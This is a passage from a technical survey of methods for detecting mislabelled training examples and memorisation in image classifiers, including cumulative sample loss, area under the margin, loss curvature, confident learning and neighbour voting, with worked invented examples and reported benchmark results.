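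An auditor can also read the loss too early. On Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the labels with wrong ones. After two epochs, the networks predicted only 47–48% of the given labels. About 60% of the given labels were correct, so many correct labels still looked like errors.

In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) measure the *effective rank* of the last-layer gradients, which is roughly the number of directions over which the gradients of different examples spread. The effective rank rises while a network fits wrong labels, because each wrong label needs its own correction, and falls afterwards. It peaked at about 29 with clean labels and 97 when 60% of the labels were wrong. They then ranked examples by how much removing each one's gradient would lower the effective rank. At the peak, on average 94 of the top 100 examples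 in CIFAR-10N had wrong labels. The signal weakens once the network has fitted the labels, and an auditor can identify the peak only after training has passed it, so the method requires saved checkpoints.

### Cumulative sample loss

Adding up the loss over the whole run avoids having to choose an epoch. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, call the total *cumulative sample loss* (CSL):

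CSL(z) = Σ over training steps t of L(z, θ_t)

where θ_t stands for the parameters at step t. In practice, researchers can record the loss at the end of each epoch and take the average, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026). The sum and the average rank examples in the same order.

Here are invented losses for three images over eight epochs:

| Epoch | Clear truck, labelled "truck" | Truck seen from above, labelled "truck" | Cat, labelled "chair" |
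|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Sum** | **1.1** | **6.1** | **16.9** |

The final losses are almost the same, but the sums differ widely. The last epochs add very little to any of the sums, so training longer than necessary does little harm to the ranking. The truck seen from above still scores over five times as high as the clear truck, even though both are labelled correctly. If the truck seen from above also looked like a ship, its losses could resemble those of the mislabelled cat.

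Ravikumar and colleagues prefer a sum to a *learning time*, such as the first epoch in which the network predicts the label, because learning is noisy. In one of their illustrations, the network first gets an example right in epoch 3 (counting from 0), loses it in epoch 5 and again in epoch 8, and gets it right reliably only from epoch 9. A sum changes little if one prediction crosses a threshold.

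#### What it costs

Ravikumar and colleagues say CSL requires no extra computation because training already computes the losses. However, those losses come from randomly altered images and from parameters that change during the epoch. Measuring the loss on every unaltered image at the end of each epoch adds one forward pass per image, which computes only the prediction and the loss. Backpropagation takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so training on an image takes about as long as three forward passes. The extra pass therefore makes training about a third longer.

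The estimate that CSL takes four orders of magnitude less compute than memorisation scores assumes that those scores require retraining up to 10,000 models. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, each on 70% of the data, which takes the same compute as 2,800 training runs on the full dataset. A smaller audit that trains 500 models on half of the data takes the same compute as 250 full runs.

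#### How well it finds wrong labels

Ravikumar and colleagues gave 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the CIFAR images random wrong labels (symmetric noise) and trained a ResNet18 for 200 epochs. CSL detected the mislabelled images with an AUC of 0.985–0.987 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.99 on CIFAR-100, higher than the other detectors they tested. With 1% noise on CIFAR-10, an AUC of 0.985 means that, on average, about 770 of the 49,500 correctly labelled images rank above a mislabelled one.

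They also planted 250 duplicates in each dataset, and CSL found them with an AUC of 0.98–0.99. High loss is a natural sign of duplicates with different labels, because a network gives identical images identical predictions. The best it can do for two conflicting labels is to give each a probability of 0.5, so the average loss on the pair can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. The images with the highest CSL in the unmodified CIFAR-100 included copies of the same image, some labelled "crab" and others "spider". Duplicates with the same label reinforce each other, so they should have lower losses than single images.

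#### What the theorems cover

Ravikumar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about training,

average memorisation score ≤ (average CSL + β − ξ) / L

Here β limits how much removing one example can change the loss, L is the largest possible loss, and ξ is an offset that brings CSL into the right range. The proof bounds average memorisation by average learning time, and average learning time by average CSL. Learning time here means how long the loss stays sensitive to small changes in the input.

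The theorem relates averages over examples, so it does not limit any single example's score. If it limits the average memorisation score of 1,000 examples to 0.1, the network could have memorised 100 completely and the other 900 not at all. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so a group with low CSL must have low average memorisation, but a group with high CSL may have it too.

The plots that support the theory use averages too. Ravikumar and colleagues grouped examples with similar scores and found a nearly linear relationship between the group averages. For individual CIFAR-100 images, the correlation between CSL and the memorisation score was 0.79, so CSL accounts for about 62% of the variation in that score.

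### Area under the margin

A *logit* is the raw score that a network gives to a class before it converts the scores into probabilities. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, define an example's *margin* as the logit of its assigned label minus the largest of the other logits. A positive margin means that the network predicts the label. The *area under the margin* (AUM) is the average margin over the epochs:

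AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σ over epochs t of [z_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of z_i(x)]

where z_i is the logit for class i. Low values are suspicious. For the three images above, the margins in the first five epochs might be:

| Epoch | Clear truck | Truck seen from above | Cat labelled "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | −3.0 |
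| 5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| **AUM** | **3.6** | **0.5** | **−2.8** |

The cat has a negative margin because the network has learned from other images to give it a higher logit for "cat" than for "chair". Averaging the margin over training also matters. When Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled CIFAR image, the two curves crossed several times during training, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

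#### Setting the threshold with a fake class

Zero is a poor threshold. In CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the *correct* examples had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues instead create some errors on purpose and measure how they behave:

1. Add a class that doesn't exist. If the dataset has N examples in c classes, move N/(c + 1) random examples into the new class. For 45,000 images in ten classes, that is about 4,090.
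2. Train the network until the first planned cut in the learning rate, typically about halfway through training, and record the AUM of every example. Stopping there keeps the network from fitting most of the wrong labels.
3. Find the 99th percentile of the AUMs in the fake class, and flag every other example at or below that value.
4. Repeat with a different set of examples in the fake class, because the first run could not judge the ones it had relabelled.

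The two half-length runs together take about as much compute as one normal training run. Nothing in the relabelled images indicates the fake class, so the network can only learn their labels by memorising them. Giving the images random existing labels would be less reliable, since a few might receive their true label by chance.

The 99th percentile is chosen for high recall. If real errors behave like the planted ones, the rule catches about 99% of them. The number of false alarms depends on how many correct examples have equally low margins, which the fake class doesn't measure.

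With symmetric noise, precision and recall were consistently at least 90% when errors were common. The hardest cases were datasets with many classes and few errors. Networks of different depths and designs ranked the examples almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Pleiss and colleagues also tested the threshold on the original CIFAR-100 labels by removing examples in order of AUM and retraining. Test error was lowest when they removed all the examples below the threshold and no others. This suggests that those examples made the network worse overall, though some of their labels may have been correct.

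The threshold fails when many errors follow the same pattern. If 40% of all birds have the label "dog", the network might, partway through training, give every bird a probability of 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog". The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a mislabelled bird has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. A bird in the fake class gets a probability of about 1/11 for its label, and its margin is around −1.8. The rule misses the mislabelled birds because they are well above the threshold. In the experiments, recall was still high with 20% asymmetric noise but dropped at 30% and 40%.

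### Input-loss curvature

*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) measures how sharply the loss curves when the input changes slightly, whereas an influence function uses the curvature with respect to the parameters. An image of a cat labelled "chair" is surrounded by similar images labelled "cat". To fit it, the network has to switch its answer from "cat" to "chair" and back within a small distance, which makes the loss curve sharply.

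The method avoids computing the full table of second derivatives H:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Move every pixel up or down at random by a tiny step, and compute the gradient again.
3. Take the squared length of the difference between the two gradients.
4. Average the result over several random patterns and over all epochs.

Apart from a constant, this estimates the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which are the curvatures along its main directions. Squaring keeps positive and negative curvatures from cancelling out. For example, curvatures of 3 and −4 add up to −1, which looks almost flat, but their squares add up to 25. This score takes more compute than CSL because it needs extra gradients. Ravikumar and colleagues estimate that it takes about 4 to 14 times as much compute as ordinary training.

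Garg and colleagues compared their scores with Feldman and Zhang's published ones and found a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 would mean the two sets of scores are proportional. An older measure, which uses curvature in only one direction and only at the end of training, reached 0.17 on CIFAR-100.

Some of the remaining disagreement is useful to an auditor. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels, such as "girl" and "baby". In ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 images belonged to such pairs. The published memorisation scores had not singled out these pairs. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the networks used for those scores, which did not fit their training data completely.

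The definition of the memorisation score helps explain why it ranks duplicate images with conflicting labels below many ordinary rare images. A network trained on both copies can predict only one of the two labels, so each has a chance of about 0.5. If one copy is removed, the network learns the other copy's label, and the chance that it predicts the removed copy's label falls to about 0. The memorisation score is the difference, about 0.5. With weight decay, curvature matched the memorisation scores better but caught only a few of these pairs, so Garg and colleagues recommend running it both with and without weight decay.

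The reported accuracy of curvature as an error detector varies. On CIFAR-100 with 1–10% symmetric noise, Garg and colleagues measured an AUC that fell from 0.91 to 0.84 as noise increased. Ravikumar and colleagues later reported about 0.99 for the same score, dataset and noise levels. They used the original paper's recommended settings for calculating curvature, so differences in how the networks were trained are a likely cause. An auditor shouldn't rely on either figure without first testing the score on errors planted in the data to be audited.

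Curvature may also work less well outside classification. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests it on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Average curvature indicated well how much a whole model had memorised, but the curvature of a single training image poorly predicted how often the model copied that image.

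### Other scores from the same run

A *forgetting event* happens when a network that predicted an example's label correctly stops doing so later in training. Counting these events takes almost no computation, but an example whose label the network never learns has none, so an auditor has to treat it separately. A related score is the first iteration after which the network always predicts the example's label. Kozal and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between this score and the memorisation score.

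*Dataset maps* plot each example by the average probability the model assigns to its label across epochs and how much that probability varies. Easy examples have a high average and vary little, ambiguous ones vary a lot, and hard ones have a consistently low probability. Wrong labels often fall in the hard region, but this depends on when training stops. In the invented loss table, the mislabelled cat's probability averages 0.03 over the first four epochs and hardly varies. Over all eight epochs, it averages 0.34 and varies even more than the probability for the truck seen from above, so the cat would move into the ambiguous region.

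*Early gradient-norm scores* measure the length of an example's gradient in the first few epochs, averaged over several short runs from different starting parameters. A simpler version measures only the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label. Both scores need to be measured early in training because the gradient shrinks as the network fits the label. *Variance of gradients* measures how much the gradient with respect to the input fluctuates during training. The survey *SoK* (2023) reports that the method's inventors consider high-variance examples more atypical and more prone to memorisation.

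*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents the *cumulative sample gradient* (CSG), which adds up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input over training. Ravikumar and colleagues report that these gradients rise, peak and decline, and that the overall size of the network's parameters follows a matching course. They suggest stopping when the parameters reach their largest size, which requires no validation data. They also report that CSG is about 10 times faster to compute than CSL and up to five orders of magnitude faster than memorisation scores. CSL already takes little more computation than one training run, so most of the tenfold speedup must come from stopping early, which an auditor could also do when recording losses.

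### Which properties of memorisation these scores reproduce

Ravikumar and colleagues compared several scores with Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation scores, and the table gives the correlations. *Loss sensitivity* is an older score based on how quickly the loss changes with the input.

| Score | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised |
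|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sample loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Forgetting events | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Input-loss curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The best scores separate easy examples from memorised ones fairly well, but they don't reproduce the order among the most memorised examples, which are the ones an auditor reads. Correlations are usually lower within a narrow range of scores, but an auditor still needs that order to decide which examples to check first.

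For the 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images, CSL has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the memorisation scores, but a correlation of only 0.40. Cosine similarity is high whenever two lists contain only positive numbers of similar size. If all the memorisation scores in a group lie between 0.8 and 1, a list that gives every image the same score has a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with them, even though it doesn't rank the images. CSL's cosine similarity also varies between tests. Over all of CIFAR-100, it was 0.87 in the main comparison, which used an Inception network, but 0.70 in another test of an Inception network in the same study and 0.61 with VGG16.

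CSL does reproduce one property of memorisation scores, which Ravikumar and colleagues tested separately. Images that score high on either measure need only a small, deliberately chosen change to their pixels for the network's prediction to change.

Scores from a single training run are worse at showing how memorisation changes with network size. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, estimated memorisation scores for networks of 8 to 110 layers, training each on 400 random subsets. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. At 20 layers the networks already fitted all their training labels, and further depth only improved predictions for examples left out of training.

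Most individual scores were also close to 0 or 1, and more so in larger networks. As networks grew, most examples became less memorised, but some became more memorised, particularly ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Lukasik and colleagues found that the single-run scores they tested did not capture this growing split. A larger network may therefore make a wrong label easier to spot in a retraining audit but not in a training-dynamics score.

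Ravikumar and colleagues say that CSL does capture the two-peaked pattern, but the histograms they cite show learning times, and they describe CSL's own histograms as long-tailed. They also don't test whether the pattern gets stronger in larger networks. Without a clear gap between two groups of scores, an auditor has to choose a cut-off another way, such as by using a fake class or reading down the list until errors become rare.

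A more basic difference is that every score here comes from a network that trained on the example. As with TracIn, the score measures how hard the label was to learn, which can differ from how much predicting the label depended on training on that example. Two copies of a mislabelled photograph can both get a high CSL even if their leave-one-out scores are low. Correctly labelled images from a class the network learns slowly can also get a high CSL, even if the network would eventually have predicted each label from the other images.

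## Label checks from held-out predictions and from neighbours

An auditor can check a suspect label using predictions from models that trained only on other examples. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to do this that needs about four models instead of hundreds and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

### Confident learning step by step

1. Split the data at random into k equal parts, called folds. Northcutt and colleagues used four.
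2. For each fold, train a model on the other folds, then record the probability it gives to each class for every example in the fold. These probabilities are *out-of-sample*, because the model never saw the example.
3. For each class, take all examples with that label and average the probability of that class. The average is the class's threshold.
4. Count an example as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave it out of the count.
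5. Enter the counts in a table of given labels against likely true labels, called the *confident joint*.
6. Use a pruning rule to decide which examples to flag.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog".

| Given label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | Cat |
| Cat | 0.25 | 0.75 | Dog (likely error) |
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.60 | Neither |
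| Dog | 0.75 | 0.25 | Neither |

In the last two rows, the model's prediction differs from the label, but its probability is too low for the example to count. A probability of 0.75 is enough for "dog" but not for "cat", because the model usually gives higher probabilities to images labelled "cat".

For 1,000 images of each label, the table of counts might be:

| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Not counted |
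|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| Dog | 30 | 570 | 400 |

To estimate the error rate, confident learning scales each row up to its full 1,000 images. The 80 likely dogs are a tenth of the 800 images counted in the first row, so they become 100. The 30 likely cats become 50. The estimate is 150 wrong labels, or 7.5%.

The simplest pruning rule flags the 110 images that the table counts as errors. *Prune by class* uses the scaled numbers instead, so it flags the 100 images labelled "cat" with the lowest probability of being cats and the 50 labelled "dog" with the lowest probability of being dogs. *Prune by noise rate* flags, for each pair of given and likely labels, the examples where the likely label's probability exceeds the given label's by the most. These two rules pick the same images when there are two classes but can differ when there are more, and a stricter rule flags only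 the examples that both select.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% asymmetric noise, the simplest rule had a precision of 67–70% and a recall of 86–88%. Training four models, each on three-quarters of the data, takes about as much compute as three full training runs, compared with 2,800 for Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 scores.

The table can also expose badly defined classes. In ImageNet, the largest count of likely errors was 645 images labelled "projectile" that looked like missiles. Other counts involved tubs and bathtubs, or a type of swimsuit that ImageNet lists as two classes. Correcting individual labels would not solve these problems.

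### What the class thresholds add

The thresholds help when many errors follow the same pattern. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 dogs, all labelled correctly, and 1,000 birds, 600 of them mislabelled "dog". A model trained on these labels might give every bird a probability of 0.4 for "bird" and 0.6 for "dog". An auditor who flags every label that differs from the model's top prediction would flag the 400 correctly labelled birds and miss the 600 errors.

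Confident learning does better here. Its threshold for "bird" is 0.4, the average predicted probability of "bird" among images with that label. The threshold for "dog" is 0.85, because the real dogs raise the average. Every bird reaches the "bird" threshold but not the "dog" threshold, so the method counts all 600 mislabelled birds as likely birds.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds every error even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate, provided mainly that no inaccuracy moves a probability across its threshold. In the bird example, the probabilities lie exactly on the threshold of 0.4. If real predictions varied evenly around that value, about half of the mislabelled birds would fall below it and go uncounted. The proof also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which did not hold for the human labels in CIFAR-10N.

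### How it relates to the memorisation score

Of the two groups of models that the memorisation score compares, confident learning keeps only those that did not train on the example. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, write the underlying score as an average:

held-out confidence of (x, y) = average probability of y given x, over models that did not train on (x, y)

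If we replace each probability with 1 when the model predicts the label and 0 when it doesn't, we get the second term of the memorisation score. This term is also the C-score at a single subset size.

Ordinary cross-validation leaves each example out of only one model's training set, so the example's result depends on that model's seed. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds and averaging the example's results gives a more stable estimate.

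The dropped term hardly matters when models fit nearly all their training labels, because it is then close to 1 for every example. It matters more when they don't, and leaving it out can help or hurt:

- **It helps with labels that the model never fits.** As with the C-score, a cat labelled "chair" that the network fails to learn still looks suspicious, despite its low memorisation score.
- **It hurts when the model is too weak.** Suppose a small network gives leopards a probability of only 0.1 for "leopard", whether or not it trained on them. A ranking by held-out confidence puts every leopard near the top, even though the labels are correct. The memorisation scores are near 0, because training on a leopard makes no difference.

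An auditor can recover the missing term with little extra computation. With four folds, three of the four models trained on any given example and one did not, so running every model on the whole dataset gives both kinds of prediction for each example.

Like leave-one-out, confident learning can miss duplicated errors. With four random folds, when one copy of a mislabelled photograph is held out, there is a three-in-four chance that the other is in the training data. Putting near-duplicates in the same fold avoids this.

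### How good the held-out models need to be

The held-out models also learn from wrong labels, which makes them worse at finding errors. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, tried to reduce this effect by changing the loss. Their *piecewise-zero loss* trains normally for one epoch, then ignores any example whose label has a probability below a cutoff. Their *blurry loss* multiplies the usual loss by a power of that probability, so doubtful examples count for less.

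Pellegrino and colleagues found that, in nearly all their tests, confident learning detected label errors better with these losses than with earlier ones designed for noisy labels. But they used known errors to search for the best cutoff or power on each dataset, and left the earlier losses at their recommended settings. An auditor would have to plant errors to tune the new losses in the same way.

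Poor held-out predictions can badly harm a classifier if an auditor removes flagged examples without checking them. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, cleaned 16 datasets without first adding any errors. On a dataset of bean varieties, removing the examples flagged by confident learning cut the final classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 92% to 57%, so the method must have removed many useful examples.

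Confident learning can work much better with a stronger model. When Li and colleagues used an image network already trained on other data, the method's estimates of the error rate were mostly between 70% and 101% of the true rate.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Models trained on imbalanced data are often underconfident about rare classes, so a detector based on low confidence may flag too many examples from those classes.

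Chibane and colleagues tested calibration on text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, that had been labelled by simple keyword rules. Without calibration, the five labels ranked most suspect were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, the top of the list included adverts wrongly labelled as legitimate.

Calibration uses a set of held-out examples to fit a curve that converts a model's confidence into the accuracy observed on those examples. If a detector uses several models, each gets its own curve. This method was tested on 19 text and tabular datasets with four detectors, including AUM and held-out confidence. Calibrated detectors no longer flagged rare classes disproportionately, and classifiers trained on the filtered data had a significantly lower test loss. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off at around 100.

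The calibration examples should have correct labels. When their labels were as noisy as the training labels, the results were about as good as without calibration. This comparison only suggests that noisy calibration does no harm, though Chibane and colleagues still describe calibration as consistently beneficial.

The study used linear classifiers and measured the final test loss, not the share of errors found. It also tested held-out confidence without confident learning's class thresholds. Those thresholds already correct for some differences between classes, so the study doesn't show how much calibration would add to the full confident learning method. A simpler correction that shifts each class to the same average confidence had little or no effect.

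### Voting by neighbours

An auditor can also check labels without training a classifier. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) describes SimiFeat, a method that uses the features a pretrained network (the encoder) gives for each input. For each example, SimiFeat finds the others with the most similar features, typically the ten nearest, and compares their labels with the label under test. The encoder must not have trained on the labels being audited, or it may have the same leak that made retraining only the last layer useless.

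The voting version flags an example if its label differs from the most common label nearby. The ranking version gives each example a score:

score = share of neighbours with the given label / √(sum of the squared shares of all labels)

| Labels of the ten neighbours | Given label | Share with that label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cat, 4 dog | Cat | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 6 cat, 4 dog | Dog | 0.4 | 0.55 |
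| 4 cat, 3 dog, 3 chair | Cat | 0.4 | 0.69 |

The last two images have the same share of matching neighbours, but the one labelled "dog" is more suspicious, and is scored as such, because most of its neighbours share a different label.

SimiFeat then ranks the examples within each given label and flags those with the lowest scores. It decides how many to flag by estimating the error rate from how often close neighbours have the same label. For example, if neighbours always share a true class and 20% of the labels in a balanced two-class dataset are wrong at random, two neighbours' labels agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An auditor can work backwards from the observed agreement to the error rate.

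The method assumes *label clusterability*, meaning that an example and its k nearest neighbours have the same true class. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) defines this condition, and its error-rate estimate requires it only for the two nearest neighbours. Zhu and colleagues allow it to fail with a small probability δ. A larger k gives more votes but makes the condition harder to meet.

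Even when the condition holds, label errors that follow a pattern can make the neighbours' vote wrong. With ten neighbours, ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the most common label is wrong only about 2% of the time, because the errors are spread over nine classes. If all the errors go to one other class, the most common label is wrong about 27% of the time.

Neighbour voting handles duplicates better than leave-one-out does. If a mislabelled photograph has one copy with the same wrong label, the other nine of its ten nearest neighbours can still outvote the copy. Neighbour voting can wrongly flag a rare but correctly labelled image, because the image's nearest neighbours may belong to another class. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) notes that SimiFeat is sensitive to the choice of encoder and distance measure.

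### Extending the check to captions

Captions don't fall into a fixed set of classes, so their neighbours can't vote. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *LEMON*, instead use CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same feature space, with matching pairs close together. Their method, LEMoN, adds up three distances, with a weight on each of the last two:

1. The distance between the image and its own caption.
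2. The average distance between this caption and the captions of the most similar images.
3. The average distance between this image and the images that belong to the most similar captions.

In one LEMoN example, a photograph of a train has the caption "This is a plane from the front view". Similar photographs have captions about trains, and similar captions belong to photographs of planes, so both neighbour terms are large. LEMoN gives less weight to distant neighbours and to neighbours whose own captions fit their images badly.

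Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a simplified model of the distances, a neighbour term does better than chance if some neighbours have correct captions, some neighbouring captions also describe the image, and unrelated images are farther apart on average than related ones. The signal gets weaker as more neighbours have wrong captions.

They tested LEMoN by giving 40% of the images a caption from another image. The table shows the AUC for finding the swapped captions.

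| Dataset | Image–caption distance alone | LEMoN with fixed settings | LEMoN with tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k (photographs) | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.945 |
| MS COCO (photographs) | 0.938 | 0.920 | 0.956 |
| Film posters and plot summaries | 0.851 | 0.843 | 0.860 |
| Chest X-rays and reports | 0.641 | 0.663 | 0.704 |

With fixed settings, LEMoN did worse than the plain image–caption distance on three of the four datasets. Tuning the settings requires examples already known to be right or wrong, but 100–500 were enough.

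The encoder made a bigger difference than the neighbours. On the X-rays, tuned LEMoN's AUC rose from 0.70 with a general biomedical encoder to 0.77 with one trained from scratch on the noisy X-ray data, and to 0.89 with one trained on clean data from the same source.

### What people found when they checked the flags

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag labels in ten well-known datasets. They showed each flagged example they checked to five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it.

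| Dataset | Flags checked | Confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

Across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of flags on average, and the average estimated error rate was 3.3%. Some false alarms were atypical examples, such as a close-up of part of a sewing machine and a runway seen from inside a cockpit.

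The workers agreed on a replacement label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet. In another 597 images, they saw both the given label and the model's suggestion. For the rest, they rejected both labels or reached no majority.

These error rates are lower limits, because the workers saw only flagged examples. As Goswami and colleagues point out, such a review measures precision but not recall. Northcutt and colleagues therefore asked experts to review 1,934 ImageNet images, some flagged and some not. The experts averaged 67 seconds per label, compared with 5 for the workers. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others, which raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%.

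Confident learning flagged only 11% of ImageNet images, so these figures imply that it caught about a quarter of the errors. It caught about 40% of the clear mistakes, where the experts preferred the model's suggested label. Most of the errors it missed were images that also showed something from another class.

Correcting the ImageNet labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the 1,428 images with an agreed replacement label, the ranking almost reversed. The model that best matched the original labels fell to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the patterns in wrong labels more closely. The choice of images may also have contributed, because each replacement label began as a prediction from a ResNet-50, which came second on the corrected labels.

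The labels that a model flags as doubtful may also differ from those that people doubt. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors that confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) later checked the labels of all 400,000 scanned pages in a standard dataset for classifying documents. The original release didn't define its 16 categories, so they had to write definitions first. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

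The best reported model disagrees with 1.2% of the test labels. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole dataset, checking where that model disagrees could reveal at most about one error in nine. Near-duplicates may partly explain this. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, so a model could learn a wrong label from the training copy and repeat it on the test copy.

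## How the methods compare at finding wrong labels

Most studies of error detection compare a new score with one or two older ones. In November 2026, Li and colleagues compared influence estimates, losses and held-out predictions on the same wrong labels to test their own detector, the *label-swap test*. This test suits an auditor who has the training data and a finished model that has fitted the wrong labels, but no checkpoints.

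### How the label-swap test works

Fitting a wrong label shrinks its gradient, so scores that depend on the gradient's length lose their signal. The label-swap test ignores the length and compares which parameters the gradient would change most:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on an example under its given label, for selected layers in the last four blocks of the network.
2. Drop the signs and divide by the total, so that the entries add up to 1. Li and colleagues call the result the *gradient allocation*. Gradients of (0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01) and (2, −1, 0, 1) both give (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25).
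3. Average the allocations of all examples with the same given label, leaving out the example under test.
4. Calculate a margin, which is the allocation's cosine similarity to its own class average minus its highest similarity to any other class average.
5. Find the other class whose average the allocation resembles most. Treat that class as the label, and repeat the calculation.
6. Flag the example if the second margin is larger than the first.

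Here are some invented margins for two images labelled "dog":

| Image | Margin as "dog" | Nearest other class | Margin as that class | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.21 | Cat | −0.05 | No |
| Cat | −0.05 | Cat | 0.18 | Yes |

In each layer, the gradient combines the layer's input, which depends on the image, with an error signal, which depends on the label. The cat image mislabelled "dog" has the inputs of a cat and the error signal of a dog, so its allocation fits neither class well. Changing the label to "cat" makes the error signal match the inputs. The error signal shrinks as the model fits the label, but the division in step 2 cancels that out.

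Both parts of step 2 are necessary. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, the AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.784 when Li and colleagues left out the division, and to 0.765 when they kept the signs. Cosine similarity already ignores the length of the example's own gradient, so the division must help by stopping a few large gradients from dominating the class averages.

The choice of layers matters too. Over 11 sets of labels, the average AUC was 0.958 using the last four blocks but only 0.654 using the final classification layer. This fits Feldman and Zhang's conclusion that most memorisation happens before the final layer.

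### Results on image classifiers

Li and colleagues used two networks already trained on ImageNet: ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network. They trained each on 11 sets of noisy labels, five times per set, usually for 40 epochs. Training continued well past the point of best test accuracy, so the networks had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. Every method then scored the same 5,000 training images. They used the true labels only to grade the results.

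The table gives AUCs for ViT-S, including results on two extra sets with asymmetric noise. TracIn here is the sum of self-influence over five checkpoints. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and Li and colleagues drew one per image at random. Food-101N has photographs of dishes labelled by web search.

| Labels (share wrong) | Self-influence, final model | Loss, final model | TracIn | Confident learning | Label-swap, final model | Loss after epoch 2 |
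|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest (39%) | 0.747 | 0.757 | 0.934 | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker (17%) | 0.837 | 0.842 | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100N, human (41%) | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.912 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10H, human (5%) | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.900 | – |
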